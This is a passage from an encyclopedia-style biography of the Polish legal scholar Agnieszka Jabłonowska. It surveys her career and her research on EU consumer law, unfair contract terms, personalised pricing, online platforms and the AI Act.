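# Agnieszka Jabłonowska, Polish scholar of consumer law and digital regulation

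## Education, posts and the EU law she works on

Agnieszka Jabłonowska is a Polish legal scholar who studies how European Union (EU) consumer law applies to online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Consumer law governs what a business must tell people who buy for private purposes, how it may advertise, and which contract terms it may hold them to. Her work covers cases where the trader is a booking site or a social network, or where software decides which offer each customer sees. She took her doctorate at the University of Lodz in 2021 and has held research posts at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, the Polish Academy of Sciences and Leiden University. She has written most of her work with others, including computer scientists who build software that searches contracts for unfair terms.

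### Education and posts

Jabłonowska has a master's degree from Lodz, which included a year at the Humboldt University of Berlin, according to her Leiden University staff profile, *Agnieszka Jablonowska*. After earning it, she applied for her own grant from the National Science Centre, Poland's public funder of basic research, under a number that dates from 2015. She proposed to compare how Polish, German, EU and American law treat the "collaborative economy", meaning platforms such as Airbnb through which private individuals rent out rooms or share other possessions for money. The problems included whether the platform is itself a party to the contract between its users or only an intermediary, which may affect its liability, and how the law should classify users who supply the goods or services.

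She then took an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, at the EUI. In her thesis, Jabłonowska (2017), *Status-related consumer protection in the digital economy*, she examined whether it still makes sense to tie legal protection to the status of "consumer" as markets move online. Hans-W. Micklitz, a professor at the institute, supervised it. The thesis is dated 30 November 2017, and the EUI's record says the degree was awarded on 25 January 2018.

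Jabłonowska had support from the Foundation for Polish Science as a doctoral researcher at Lodz, according to the author note on her blog posts from the period. She was also working on two outside projects at the time. ARTSY, the EUI's project on artificial intelligence systems and consumer law and policy, reported in 2018. She also worked on model rules for online platforms being drafted by the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars.

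Jabłonowska also joined a larger project on AI at Lodz, led by the law professor Monika Namysłowska. The National Science Centre's *Consumer Protection and Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to survey business practices, then compare Polish, German, French and EU consumer law, with an ethicist working alongside the lawyers, and finally search data protection and anti-discrimination law for answers that consumer law lacks. The project's grant funded the research for Jabłonowska (2023), *EU consumer law and technology*, a handbook chapter published after she had moved to the Netherlands.

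In her doctoral dissertation, *Consumer protection and the platform-driven transformation of the travel sector*, she examines holiday lets and passenger transport booked through platforms and considers whether the EU should raise the level of consumer protection in these areas. She returned to the subject in her book *Consumer Protection and Online Travel Platforms* (Springer, 2025).

Between Lodz and Leiden, Jabłonowska first held a Max Weber Fellowship, a postdoctoral position at the EUI. She then became an assistant professor at the Institute of Law Studies of the Polish Academy of Sciences, where she worked on a project about automatically checking terms of service, the standard contracts that online providers write in advance and consumers accept without negotiation. Her profile at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, *Agnieszka Jabłonowska*,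 gives the order of these posts but no dates.

The National Science Centre funded that project too, with Micklitz as principal investigator. He started from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that the power of big business gives rise to a countervailing power on the other side of the market. In this project, AI was to supply that countervailing power. The researchers planned to build a knowledge base from the EU's rules on unfair terms and data protection, and from the guidelines and court judgments that interpret them, so that software could give reasons for its assessments. They also wanted to measure how clearly a document is written. According to the abstract, the work could lead to free phone apps and browser plug-ins that would let anyone check a contract before accepting it.

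While she was at the Academy, Jabłonowska was also a fellow at HIIG's AI & Society Lab, where she studied how to judge whether a business is transparent with its customers and how transparent the tools used to judge this need to be. Leiden's profile also lists visiting stays, again without dates, at the European Legal Studies Institute in Osnabrück and the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg, both in Germany; the Tilburg Institute for Private Law in the Netherlands; and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

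In January 2023 she joined Leiden as a postdoctoral researcher on "These Shoes Don't Fit!", a project on how to protect consumers whose identities no longer match the law's single model of a consumer. The project has a Vici grant, which the Dutch Research Council awards to experienced researchers. Leiden University lists six contributors to the kick-off meeting on 1 and 2 June 2023, including Jabłonowska and the private-law scholar Vanessa Mak. The university places her in its Institute of Private Law rather than in eLaw, its centre for law and digital technologies.

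Her current employer is uncertain. Her Leiden profile now gives her title as "Guest researcher", but the biography below it still describes her postdoctoral post, and the change is undated. The Brussels School of Competition lists her on its professors page with a shorter version of the same biography. Neither page names a newer employer, and HIIG's page lists nothing after the Polish Academy of Sciences.

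### Collaborators

Many of her co-authors are associated with CLAUDETTE, a research project and software system that uses machine learning to flag potentially unfair clauses in terms of service. She and seven of them published *The Force Awakens*, a 2020 article on AI for consumer law. Slides from a talk at the University of Bologna list all eight, including Micklitz, who supervised her thesis and later headed the project behind her Academy post, and Giovanni Sartor, who works on law and computing at Bologna and the EUI.

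Francesca Lagioia, a legal scholar at the same two institutions, and Marco Lippi, a computer scientist now at the University of Florence, were also among the eight. Both kept working with Jabłonowska after she moved to Leiden. They wrote *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues, 2024) with the computer scientist Andrea Galassi. The paper covers contracts in English, Italian, German and Polish.

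Przemysław Pałka, who also co-wrote the 2020 article, has worked with her mainly as a fellow lawyer. He co-edited the handbook that contains her 2023 chapter, and they wrote a survey of the field, *Consumer law and artificial intelligence* (Pałka and Jabłonowska, 2025), for a later handbook.

The other three collaborators share Jabłonowska's interest in legal doctrine. Namysłowska led the Lodz project on AI and published with Jabłonowska in 2022. The University of Lodz page *Monika Namysłowska* also lists Namysłowska as an expert in the European Commission's Consumer Policy Advisory Group. Giacomo Tagiuri co-wrote a 2023 article with Jabłonowska on transparency in consumer and data protection law, which is in Leiden University's publication list. Mak's work with Jabłonowska is the Leiden project on consumer identity.

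### Unfair terms

Two EU directives matter most for this research. A directive is a law that each member state must turn into national rules. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) covers what traders write into their contracts, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers how they behave towards consumers.

In February 2020, Flo, an app for tracking menstrual cycles, had terms of service under which the company was "not liable for any personal injury, including death" that resulted from using or misusing the app. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), the project's first journal paper, which Jabłonowska did not co-write, cites research by Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, which found that online contracts often limit the provider's liability. Loos and Luzak also found four other types of suspect clause: clauses that send disputes to a foreign court, apply foreign law, let the provider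 change the service unilaterally, or let it end the service unilaterally.

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that the parties have not individually negotiated. Terms of service nearly always qualify, because the user can only accept them or go elsewhere. Under Article 3(1), such a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and duties, at the consumer's expense and contrary to good faith. To assess good faith, the EU's Court of Justice told national courts in its 2013 *Aziz* judgment to ask whether a trader who dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect that person to agree to the term in a real negotiation.

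Flo's sentence does badly on both elements. It puts the whole cost of an injury on the user, who gets nothing in exchange, and few people would agree to that if asked. The first entry in the directive's annex of suspect terms covers clauses that exclude or limit a trader's liability when its own acts or omissions kill or injure a consumer. Jabłonowska notes that lawyers generally regard such clauses as unfair. Flo's wording differs slightly because it refers to the user's "use or misuse", and a company would rarely owe anything for pure misuse. But the sentence also covers ordinary use of a faulty app and makes no exception for the company's own fault. The legal experts who annotated the contracts for Galassi and colleagues marked it as clearly unfair, the worst of their three grades.

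If a court agrees, the term does not bind the consumer. An injured user could sue as though the term were absent, and the rest of the contract would stay in force if it can work without that term. The experts' grade has no such effect, since it is an opinion about a text. The 2018 *CLAUDETTE* paper points out that unfairness may also depend on the context in which a clause applies.

There are two routes to a ruling. Under individual control, a court examines the term in a dispute between one consumer and one trader. Under abstract control, a consumer organisation or a public authority can challenge the term without waiting for such a dispute. According to the paper, these controls have so far failed to stop traders from using unfair terms, which is a large part of the case for supplementing them with software.

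Under Article 4(2), a court may not review the fairness of terms that define the contract's main subject matter, or whether the price is adequate for what the consumer gets, as long as the wording is plain and intelligible. For example, if an app clearly states that it charges €10 a month, a user cannot have the fee struck down because €10 is too much for a calendar with reminders. If the wording hides the fee or makes it hard to work out, a court can review the term for fairness. The liability clause can be reviewed however clearly it is written, because it defines neither the service nor its price. The clarity of a term can therefore determine whether a court may review it, which helps to explain why transparency takes up so much of Jabłonowska's work.

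### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies before, during and after a transaction, so it reaches beyond contracts to advertising, website design and complaint handling. It has a general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence, and more specific bans on misleading and aggressive ones. An annex blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

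Jabłonowska finds the same two-part test throughout the rules outside the blacklist. The trader must have breached a standard of conduct, for instance by giving false information, and the breach must materially distort the consumer's economic behaviour or be likely to. This means it must be capable of leading people to make a decision about a purchase or contract that they would not otherwise have made.

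Flo's clause can also come under this directive. A user harmed by a fault in the app might read the clause, believe it and drop a claim she could have won. The company would then have misled her about her rights in a way that changed her decision.

Whether that is enough depends on which kind of consumer the court considers, because it does not usually ask how one particular customer reacted. It normally considers the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A trader can argue that such a person would see through an exaggerated claim or read the notice that corrects it. The court considers the "vulnerable consumer" instead where a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes its members easier to influence, and where the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. It then judges the practice by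 its effect on the average member of that group.

Both figures are hard to apply to software that adapts to each user. If a shop can tell when a customer is tired or short of money, that person may be open to pressure without belonging to any group that the directive recognises. Natali Helberger and co-authors have therefore argued that digital markets put all consumers in a structurally weaker position, which they call digital asymmetry. Changes to the law have been more modest. A 2019 reform added provisions on product rankings and online reviews, and in 2021 the European Commission issued guidance that applies the existing tests to tracking and personalisation.

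### Newer EU legislation

In her 2023 chapter, Jabłonowska also discusses two further directives. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 sets out what traders must disclose before a sale. A 2019 directive on digital content and services requires, among other things, that a digital service have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. She sees a problem with the word "normal", because where a few large companies dominate a market, their own practices may determine what counts as normal.

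The Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It aims to make the online environment safer and more predictable by setting duties for online intermediaries, including marketplaces and social networks. It sets out how these companies must deal with illegal content and explain their decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. The largest platforms have the heaviest duties, including publishing their terms of service in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services. Galassi and colleagues observe that consumer bodies in Europe tend to work in their own languages. Translated terms are therefore easier for them to monitor.

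The AI Act is also a regulation. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, after Jabłonowska's chapter went to press. It sets harmonised rules for AI systems based on their risk. It bans a few uses, makes high-risk systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and imposes disclosure duties for some others, including chatbots. Both regulations leave the consumer directives in force, so a company whose AI system complies with the AI Act can still break the law on unfair practices in how it uses that system on its customers.

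## Surveys of how businesses use AI on consumers

Jabłonowska studied what businesses do with AI, which partly determines whether the EU's consumer directives are adequate for it. She did this work in ARTSY, the EUI project that Micklitz led with support from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

### The ARTSY study

In the project's final report, *Consumer law and artificial intelligence* (2018), Jabłonowska, Kuziemski, Nowak and three colleagues set up an "AI Observatory" to document business practice in seven sectors: retail, healthcare, legal services, self-driving vehicles, finance and insurance, information services, and energy together with "smart solutions". For each sector they examined what businesses gained from AI, what consumers stood to gain or lose, and how it affected third parties. They defined AI broadly, as a set of social and technological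 practices that machine learning and big data make possible.

The team then regrouped its findings into four uses that recur across sectors: generating knowledge from data, making automated decisions (such as credit scoring), advertising and other commercial practices, and personal digital assistants. It also found contract terms tailored to the customer and customer support chatbots.

Jabłonowska and her co-authors judged these uses against four principles drawn from EU consumer law: protection of the weaker party, non-discrimination, privacy, and "regulated autonomy", the idea that people should make their own choices in the market, within rules that keep those choices genuine. They did not assess the uses against particular articles of the directives, so the report does not settle whether any given practice is illegal. It ends with 25 research questions about what regulation should aim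 for, how to achieve it, and whether the law's basic concepts still fit.

*Consumer Law in the Age of AI*, a blog post of 28 January 2019 on the project's lessons, includes several such questions. Its authors, who include Jabłonowska, Pałka, Micklitz and Sartor, asked policymakers whether it is wrong in itself for a shop to charge each customer a different price. If it is not, they asked whether tools that help consumers could make the practice more acceptable, and whether it becomes worse when applied to certain people or goods. They also asked whether there is any end point to rule out in advance, such as a "digital bazaar" where every price is personal and no alternative exists.

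The survey cannot show how common any of these uses is, because the Observatory only listed applications that businesses were developing for practical use. The list can show that some lenders score applicants with machine learning, but not what share of lenders do so or how many people are refused. The ARTSY Project post acknowledges this and calls for further research on scale. A later book chapter on EU consumer policy, *AI and the Consumer* (2021), reads the sector analysis less carefully, as showing that the use of AI "is booming in several domains". Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, use the report more appropriately, as a source of examples such as fraud prevention and machine translation.

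The inventory also covers AI only as it stood in 2018. In her 2023 handbook chapter, Jabłonowska added systems that generate text and images, such as ChatGPT.

### Case by case, and the AI Act

The team's central argument is that businesses use different technologies for different purposes and with different risks, so there is no single "AI challenge" and no single solution that can be imposed from above. For example, more accurate data about a person would help when a credit score wrongly shuts them out of a loan, but could make things worse when an advertisement reaches them at a weak moment. The team therefore wanted lawmakers to start from evidence about a specific practice, ask how serious the harm is, and choose a response to fit.

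Palka, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2018) qualified this in a short companion paper, *Before machines consume the consumers*. They wanted regulators to go case by case "though with the big picture in mind", and to act soon without rushing to political conclusions. They noted that AI can make enforcement hard in any sector, because consumers may not notice an infringement and the damage may be small for each person but spread over many. They proposed revisiting the concepts of unfair practices and unfair terms, and suggested considering extra data protection rules that would state which purposes of data processing are lawful in which markets.

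Three years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which covers all sectors but is general mainly in its form. It sorts AI systems by use, and its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. This is fairly close to working through concrete cases, even though a general law looks like the top-down approach that ARTSY advised against. The difference is that uses missing from the list carry none of the Act's high-risk duties. Retail pricing is not on the list, so a shop that sets personal prices with AI has none of these duties, however much the practice costs its customers.

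In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination and Consumer Protection* (2022), Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues objected that the 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with algorithmic discrimination "only marginally". The proposal treated bias as a matter of how developers manage their data, and imposed duties only for high-risk systems. The adopted Act has fuller rules on examining data for bias, but these too apply only to high-risk systems, so the objection still applies to ordinary retail.

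The Act's bans apply whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A seller that used AI to find people in debt and push them into ruinous purchases might fall under the ban, but one that used it to charge them €10 more for shoes probably would not, because the harm has to be significant. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, uses online betting advertisements to explore ambiguities in this ban and considers how private lawsuits could supplement regulators' work.

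Only part of the Act clearly applies at the end of 2026. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed that August. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. They may therefore not bind lenders yet.

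In their later survey, Pałka and Jabłonowska consider how far existing regulation can deal with the threats that AI poses to consumers. They present it as an overview of research directions and literature for newcomers to the field. A preprint is dated 2 April 2024, shortly before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. The chapter divides the subject into AI that businesses use on consumers, AI that businesses sell to consumers, and AI that works for consumers. This scheme is simpler than ARTSY's seven sectors and separates problems that call for different parts of the law.

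### AI used on consumers: personalised pricing

Personalised pricing means charging consumers different prices for the same thing based on data about them, where costs do not explain the difference. An insurer does this if it charges a driver more because she is unlikely to compare offers, but not if it charges her more because she is more likely to crash, since that risk raises the insurer's costs. Grochowski and colleagues cite a report that the American insurer Allstate charged customers more if they were unlikely to compare offers.

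Economists distinguish three forms of price discrimination. In first-degree price discrimination, each buyer pays the most they are willing to pay. In the second-degree form, everyone chooses from the same options, such as the basic and professional versions of a program. In the third-degree form, the seller sets a price for each group, such as students or pensioners. Machine learning blurs the line between individual and group prices, because a seller can form ever smaller groups using any features that predict what people will pay. The 2022 article covers individual prices and prices for these small groups.

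The software typically starts by grouping similar customers, using demographic details and behaviour such as browsing or activity on social networks. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member will buy at each possible price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. The seller can tolerate wrong estimates about particular people as long as the method earns more overall than the alternatives.

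Dynamic pricing responds to market conditions rather than to the individual customer. A ride-hailing app raises fares for everyone in an area when demand is high, and sellers on Amazon's marketplace use software that reacts to competitors' prices, in some cases hundreds of times a day. Pricing programs that react to each other can push prices to absurd levels, as when a book on Amazon reached more than $23 million. In experiments, programs that learn by trial and error have also coordinated on prices above the competitive level. Frequent price changes also make personalised pricing harder to detect, since two customers who see different prices cannot easily tell whether the seller has distinguished between them or the market has moved.

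An example with invented figures, not taken from her work, shows what personalised pricing can do. Three buyers would pay at most 50, 80 and 120 for a product that costs nothing to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns 150 at a price of 50, 160 at 80 and 120 at 120, so it chooses 80. The buyer who would have paid 120 gains 40, the one who would have paid 80 breaks even, and the one who could pay only 50 goes without.

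| Pricing | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 80 | 160 | 40 | 2 |
| 120 for one buyer, 50 for the others | 220 | 30 | 3 |
| A personal price for each | 250 | 0 | 3 |

With full information about each person, the seller charges 50, 80 and 120. All three buyers get the product, the total benefit to seller and buyers rises from 200 to 250, and the seller takes all 250. In the middle row, the seller can identify only the buyer willing to pay 120, and earns most by charging the other two 50 each. Compared with the single price, this leaves the buyer willing to pay 80 better off and the buyer willing to pay 120 worse off. So personalisation can shift money between consumers as well as from consumers to the seller.

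The example assumes a monopoly. Grochowski and colleagues review research finding that price discrimination by a monopolist tends to raise efficiency and reduce what consumers gain. Some economists have found that when a few firms compete, price discrimination intensifies competition and leaves consumers better off. Others reply that this benefit can disappear when sellers combine price discrimination with targeted advertising or with practices that encourage mistaken beliefs about the product. Grochowski and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, but that there is a real risk of consumers losing out.

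Its case against personalised pricing therefore rests just as much on fairness and autonomy. A reasonable argument for moderate price discrimination is that it is fairer than a single price because people with less money pay less. The authors answer that willingness to pay is a poor guide to means, since someone may accept a high price because she needs the product urgently or does not know of a cheaper one. The seller also bases the price on a data profile rather than the actual person, and the profile may carry over old patterns of discrimination by sex or ethnicity. Personalised prices are usually take-it-or-leave-it, and the authors think customers should be able to refuse personalisation and still buy the product.

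In his own later article, *Algorithmic Price Fairness*, Grochowski argues that a fair price need not be uniform, since neither contract law nor consumer law in the United States has ever given people a general right to identical prices. This is compatible with the 2022 article, which calls for a way to opt out of personalisation and for limits on its worst forms, but not for a total ban.

#### How common is it?

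A 2018 study for the European Commission covered 160 online shops and found no consistent, systematic use of personalised pricing. A 2021 study for the German justice and consumer protection ministry reached a similar conclusion. Jabłonowska cites both studies in her 2023 chapter. She notes that individual cases have been confirmed, including one by the Dutch consumer authority in 2022, and considers dynamic pricing far more prominent.

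The American evidence that the 2022 article cites is somewhat stronger, though old. A 2012 study found that prices at Amazon, Staples and the games shop Steam varied by as much as 166% with the customer's location, and a 2014 study found price differences linked to the browser or operating system. Pricing by location is at most a crude form of personalisation, and local costs may explain some of the variation.

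The European results may mean that sellers hold back because customers punish the practice when they find out, as happened to Amazon in 2000 and to Disneyland Paris in 2015, when it was criticized for charging by country of residence. The surveys may also have missed the practice, because researchers must compare what different people see at the same moment while prices keep changing. Grochowski and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. They cautiously claim that large-scale use had not yet arrived in Europe, and the evidence supports this better than it supports any claim that the practice is absent.

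More recent statements do not establish whether firms personalise prices. Grochowski writes in his later article that firms "now set individualized prices", but he uses this as a premise for a legal argument, not as a measurement. In 2025 Delta Air Lines told investors that it was using AI to improve its pricing, which the law firm Browne Jacobson discussed as a step towards personal fares. The announcement is not evidence of personalised pricing, because an airline can use AI to forecast demand for a flight and still show every customer the same fare.

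#### What EU law requires

EU consumer law has traditionally required traders to state their prices clearly but let them decide how much to charge. Since a 2019 reform, the Consumer Rights Directive has also required traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. They need not say which data they used or what others pay. The European Parliament wanted traders to disclose the main parameters, but the final text left this out. In the example above, the buyer who is charged 120 would learn that the price is personalised, but not that someone else is paying 50.

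Member states have little room to go further. The directives on consumer rights and unfair commercial practices aim at full harmonisation, so national law may be neither weaker nor stricter in the areas they cover. The rules on unfair terms leave more room. They exclude clearly worded prices from the fairness test, but the Court of Justice held in 2010 that a country may let its courts review those prices.

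A consumer who buys online can usually withdraw within 14 days, and could in principle cancel and buy again at a lower price. But it is hard to find the lower price in time if the shop recognises the customer and keeps showing them the same price.

Data protection law may offer more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a seller needs a legal basis for using someone's data to set a price, and the article describes consent as the least contentious one. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but it is unclear whether a price counts as such a decision. The Belgian data protection authority has suggested that a personalised price offer has legal effect, which would bring fully automated offers under Article 22. Guidelines by European regulators give the narrower example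 of prices so high that they prevent a person from buying.

Grochowski and colleagues want lawmakers to resolve this uncertainty and strengthen the duty to inform. Traders might have to disclose the main parameters of their personalised pricing, or the "impersonal" price that a customer would pay without personalisation. If a trader hid that a price was personalised, the customer would get longer to withdraw from the contract. They also want the law to define clearly what is forbidden, such as raising prices for people because of a known vulnerability, and they mention caps on personalised prices as an idea worth considering. In her 2023 chapter, Jabłonowska adds that a duty to inform individuals is not enough for either personalised or dynamic pricing. Both are standardised practices that affect many people at once, and traders can use either to exploit urgency, for instance by inflating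 fares after a natural disaster.

The law has changed little since. In March 2025, Cambridge University Press published a handbook on the subject and described the EU as the only liberal market economy with direct rules on algorithmic pricing. Those rules were still the 2019 disclosure duty and the GDPR's right to opt out. Jabłonowska, Lagioia and Sartor examine these rights in *Beyond the Price Tag* (2025), their chapter of the handbook. In February 2026, the Brussels think tank CERRE reported in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* that the Commission was due to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year, and listed personalisation among the central topics of debate.

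### AI sold to consumers

When the AI is the product, as with a paid digital assistant, the main question is whether it is as good as the buyer was entitled to expect. Palka and colleagues warned in 2018 that artificial agents might give consumers worse information and service. The test comes from the 2019 directive on digital content and services, whose two criteria are normal quality and reasonable expectation. Jabłonowska notes that both are hard to apply to digital services, citing a 2022 chapter on the subject that she wrote with Namysłowska.

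If an AI assistant answers one tax question in ten wrongly and all its competitors do the same, the company can argue that this is normal. Under the second criterion, that argument does not settle the matter, because a consumer may reasonably expect more than the market provides. The seller's public statements count, so a company that advertises dependable tax advice must meet a higher standard. The word "reasonable" alone gives courts little guidance beyond the need to balance the interests on each side. Jabłonowska would weigh those interests in light of the directive's aim of a high level of consumer protection, so a trader may have to consider its customers' interests carefully as well as its own profit.

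### AI used for consumers

The ARTSY team wanted the law to encourage AI that helps consumers as well as restrain AI that harms them. They did not expect businesses to supply such tools, and called on civil society to fight for them. The 2022 article applies the idea to prices. A comparison tool could show customers what others pay and point them to their rights, such as the right to withdraw consent to the use of their data. Software could also visit a shop under many invented identities and check whether the price changes with the profile, which is broadly how researchers have detected price differences.

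Sellers can respond by refusing service to people who block tracking, detecting and shutting out fake profiles, and invoking intellectual property rights against anyone who inspects their systems. Grochowski and colleagues call this a "digital arms race" and expect consumers to lose it if governments don't intervene, because businesses have more money and better technology. They recommend partnerships between research centres and public authorities, and public funding for consumer tools, including incentives for start-ups. They also suggest legal immunity for researchers, activists and authorities who use fake identities to test prices, and possibly for the general public.

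## Legal analysis of consumer status, platforms and transparency

### Who counts as a consumer

In her LL.M. thesis, Jabłonowska asked whether consumer status should still decide who gets protection. EU consumer law usually applies only when a consumer deals with a trader, and it generally defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A translator who buys a laptop for family photos therefore has consumer rights against the shop, but she usually would not if she bought the same laptop on the same terms for work.

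Jabłonowska found that the EU applies the definition of a consumer unevenly. Rules on sales, unfair terms and unfair commercial practices protect only consumers. Telecoms law mostly protects "end-users", who include businesses, and any passenger can claim compensation for a long flight delay. Data protection law covers every natural person. Lawmakers tend to choose a broad category when they mainly want to open up a market, and the narrow one when they want to protect the weaker party to a contract.

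But lawmakers use much the same tools in both areas, mainly duties to inform and cheap ways to settle disputes. These tools suit a buyer who compares offers, switches supplier and complains when something goes wrong. Jabłonowska argues that such a buyer is not so different from a small businessperson, which makes it hard to explain why the law excludes small businesses.

The line is also hard to draw. The preamble to the Consumer Rights Directive treats someone who buys partly for work as a consumer if the work purpose does not predominate. In an earlier case about which country's courts had jurisdiction, the Court of Justice had required the work purpose to be negligible. A person's status may also change during a contract. In January 2018, shortly after she finished the thesis, the Court ruled that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems was still a consumer in his dealings with Facebook although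 he published books and gave lectures. It added that a user whose activity became mainly professional could lose that status, even though the platform would have the same power over them.

She suggested that rules on information, access and dispute resolution could cover all market participants, with consumers and small firms as sub-categories where they need additional rules. Where the purpose is to protect the weak, the law could focus on actual vulnerability, including vulnerability created by data analysis. She put this tentatively, writing that "perhaps it is time to look for new techniques".

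She also called the EU's rules on resolving disputes out of court a missed opportunity. The rules set up a website for consumers and traders but took no account of the complaint systems that platforms already ran, which had more power to get both sides to take part. The EU closed the website in July 2025.

One drawback of her proposal is that it would be harder to apply than a definition. A shop can usually tell whether it is selling to a private buyer, but would need to know far more about its customers to judge who is vulnerable. The thesis also contains a tension. Jabłonowska wrote that the digital consumer probably comes closest to EU law's model of a responsible buyer, but also that businesses using AI can learn their customers' weaknesses and that information duties seem unfit to address this. She gives more weight to the second point in her later work.

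The Leiden project on diffuse consumer identities addresses the same question. According to Leiden University's *Vici grants for three Leiden researchers* (2022), Vanessa Mak set out to replace the "one-size-fits-all" consumer with a differentiated model, using comparative law, the philosophy of identity and interviews with stakeholders. The thesis was mainly about people the definition excludes, while Mak's plan also covers differences among those it includes and adds sustainability as a reason for change. In a talk at Maastricht University, Mak questioned whether information is the best basis for consumer law and considered tools ranging from information and warnings to prohibitions.

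### Responsibility in three-party deals

A tourist who books a flat through Airbnb normally contracts with the host, and the platform presents itself as an intermediary. Jabłonowska observes in her 2023 handbook chapter that the platform nevertheless seems to hold the strongest position in practice. The subtitle of her doctoral dissertation on travel platforms, "a way forward for European Union law", suggests that it proposes reforms, but her Leiden University profile gives only the title.

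The European Law Institute's Model Rules on Online Platforms, to which she contributed, would make a platform liable together with the supplier if the customer can reasonably rely on the platform having a "predominant influence" over the supplier. Signs of such influence include setting the price, writing the contract terms and withholding the supplier's identity until after the booking. The rules are a draft that lawmakers can borrow from and have no legal force of their own. A group wrote them, and her profile does not specify her part.

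The Digital Services Act has a similar test with a weaker effect. Platforms are normally exempt from liability for unlawful user content they do not know about. Under Article 6(3), a platform can lose this exemption for liability under consumer law if its design would lead an average consumer to believe that it provides the service itself or controls whoever does. Jabłonowska suggests that this might happen where the site hides the host's identity and guests can reach the host only through the platform. Even then, the guest must still find a rule of consumer law that makes the platform liable, and it is unclear which rules qualify.

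The Court of Justice set such a rule for goods in its 2016 *Wathelet* judgment. A garage had sold a used car on behalf of a private owner, and the Court held that the buyer could treat the garage as the seller if it had not told her about the owner. Jabłonowska welcomed the judgment in her thesis as support for more openness in deals with several parties. But the judgment interprets a directive on the sale of goods, so it does not directly help someone who has rented a flat.

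#### One flat, two kinds of host

In this invented example, the tourist books a flat for a week from a company that lets flats, and later books a similar one from a couple who are away on holiday. The duties in the table are current EU law, though those under the Digital Services Act do not apply to small platforms.

| Platform's duty | Company | Private couple |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the guest whether the host is a trader, relying on the host's own declaration (Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a) | Yes | Yes |
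| Warn the guest that EU consumer rights do not apply to the contract with the host (Article 6a) | No | Yes |
| Collect the host's identity details and make "best efforts" to check them (Digital Services Act, Article 30) | Yes | No |
| Design the site so that the host can give the information consumer law requires (Article 31) | Yes | No |

If the company's flat has no heating, the guest has consumer rights and the name of a business whose details the platform has tried to check. For the same problem in the couple's flat, she must rely on ordinary national contract law, and these EU rules do not require the platform to have checked their identity. Jabłonowska writes that "it is not evident why" the rules for deals between private people should protect the guest less.

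Lawmakers have a reason to be lenient with private hosts, who may rent out a home once a year and cannot be expected to know consumer law. But the duties in the table fall on the platform, which is a business dealing with a consumer, the guest, whether the host is a private person or a company. Checking a private host's identity would cost the platform about as much as checking a company's.

The lighter rules also leave a gap, because the platform can rely on the host's own declaration and a professional who claims to be a private host may escape the stricter checks. Even honest hosts may not know whether they count as private or professional. In *Kamenova* (2018), a case that Jabłonowska cites, the Court of Justice held that having eight advertisements on a sales site did not in itself make a woman a trader, and left the national court to weigh factors such as regularity and profit.

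EU lawmakers did without the distinction in a regulation on short-term rentals, which has applied since May 2026. They used the neutral word "host" for both professionals and private people. The regulation is meant to give public authorities data on rentals, so it does not close the gap in the guest's rights. Jabłonowska cited the proposal for this regulation as a sign that the EU still lacked a coherent approach to three-party deals.

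She also thinks that researchers know too little about what platforms do in practice. Companies such as Airbnb reveal little about how many problems users report to them or how they respond. She doubts that European rules automatically improve platforms' conduct elsewhere, since some platforms appear to offer fairer terms only in certain jurisdictions.

### What transparency can achieve

Many of these duties require disclosing information to consumers, and there is good evidence that consumers often ignore it. In her thesis, Jabłonowska described the readership of online terms as largely "fictitious". Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used records of software shoppers' clicks to test whether disclosure works. Displaying a licence agreement more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were equally likely to buy the product whatever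 the licence terms.

In *Rescuing Transparency in the Digital Economy* (2023), Jabłonowska and Tagiuri defend transparency against two criticisms. Critics argue that information cannot correct the imbalance of power between traders and consumers. They also argue that any description of a complex business simplifies it, which lets the company that writes the description turn it to its advantage.

The authors first establish what EU law means by the word. They examine the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the GDPR, and find seven notions of transparency. The subscription terms of an imaginary streaming service can illustrate them:

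- Access to the medium over time: the subscriber can save the terms and return to them later.
- Presentation that helps understanding: the clause on price rises is easy to find.
- Wording that helps understanding: the clause uses everyday language.
- Non-ambiguity and logical intelligibility: it has one meaning, and the subscriber can follow how it works.
- Absence of deception and confusion: the company does not advertise a "fixed price" that the clause lets it raise.
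- Completeness and specificity: the clause states when the price can rise and by how much.
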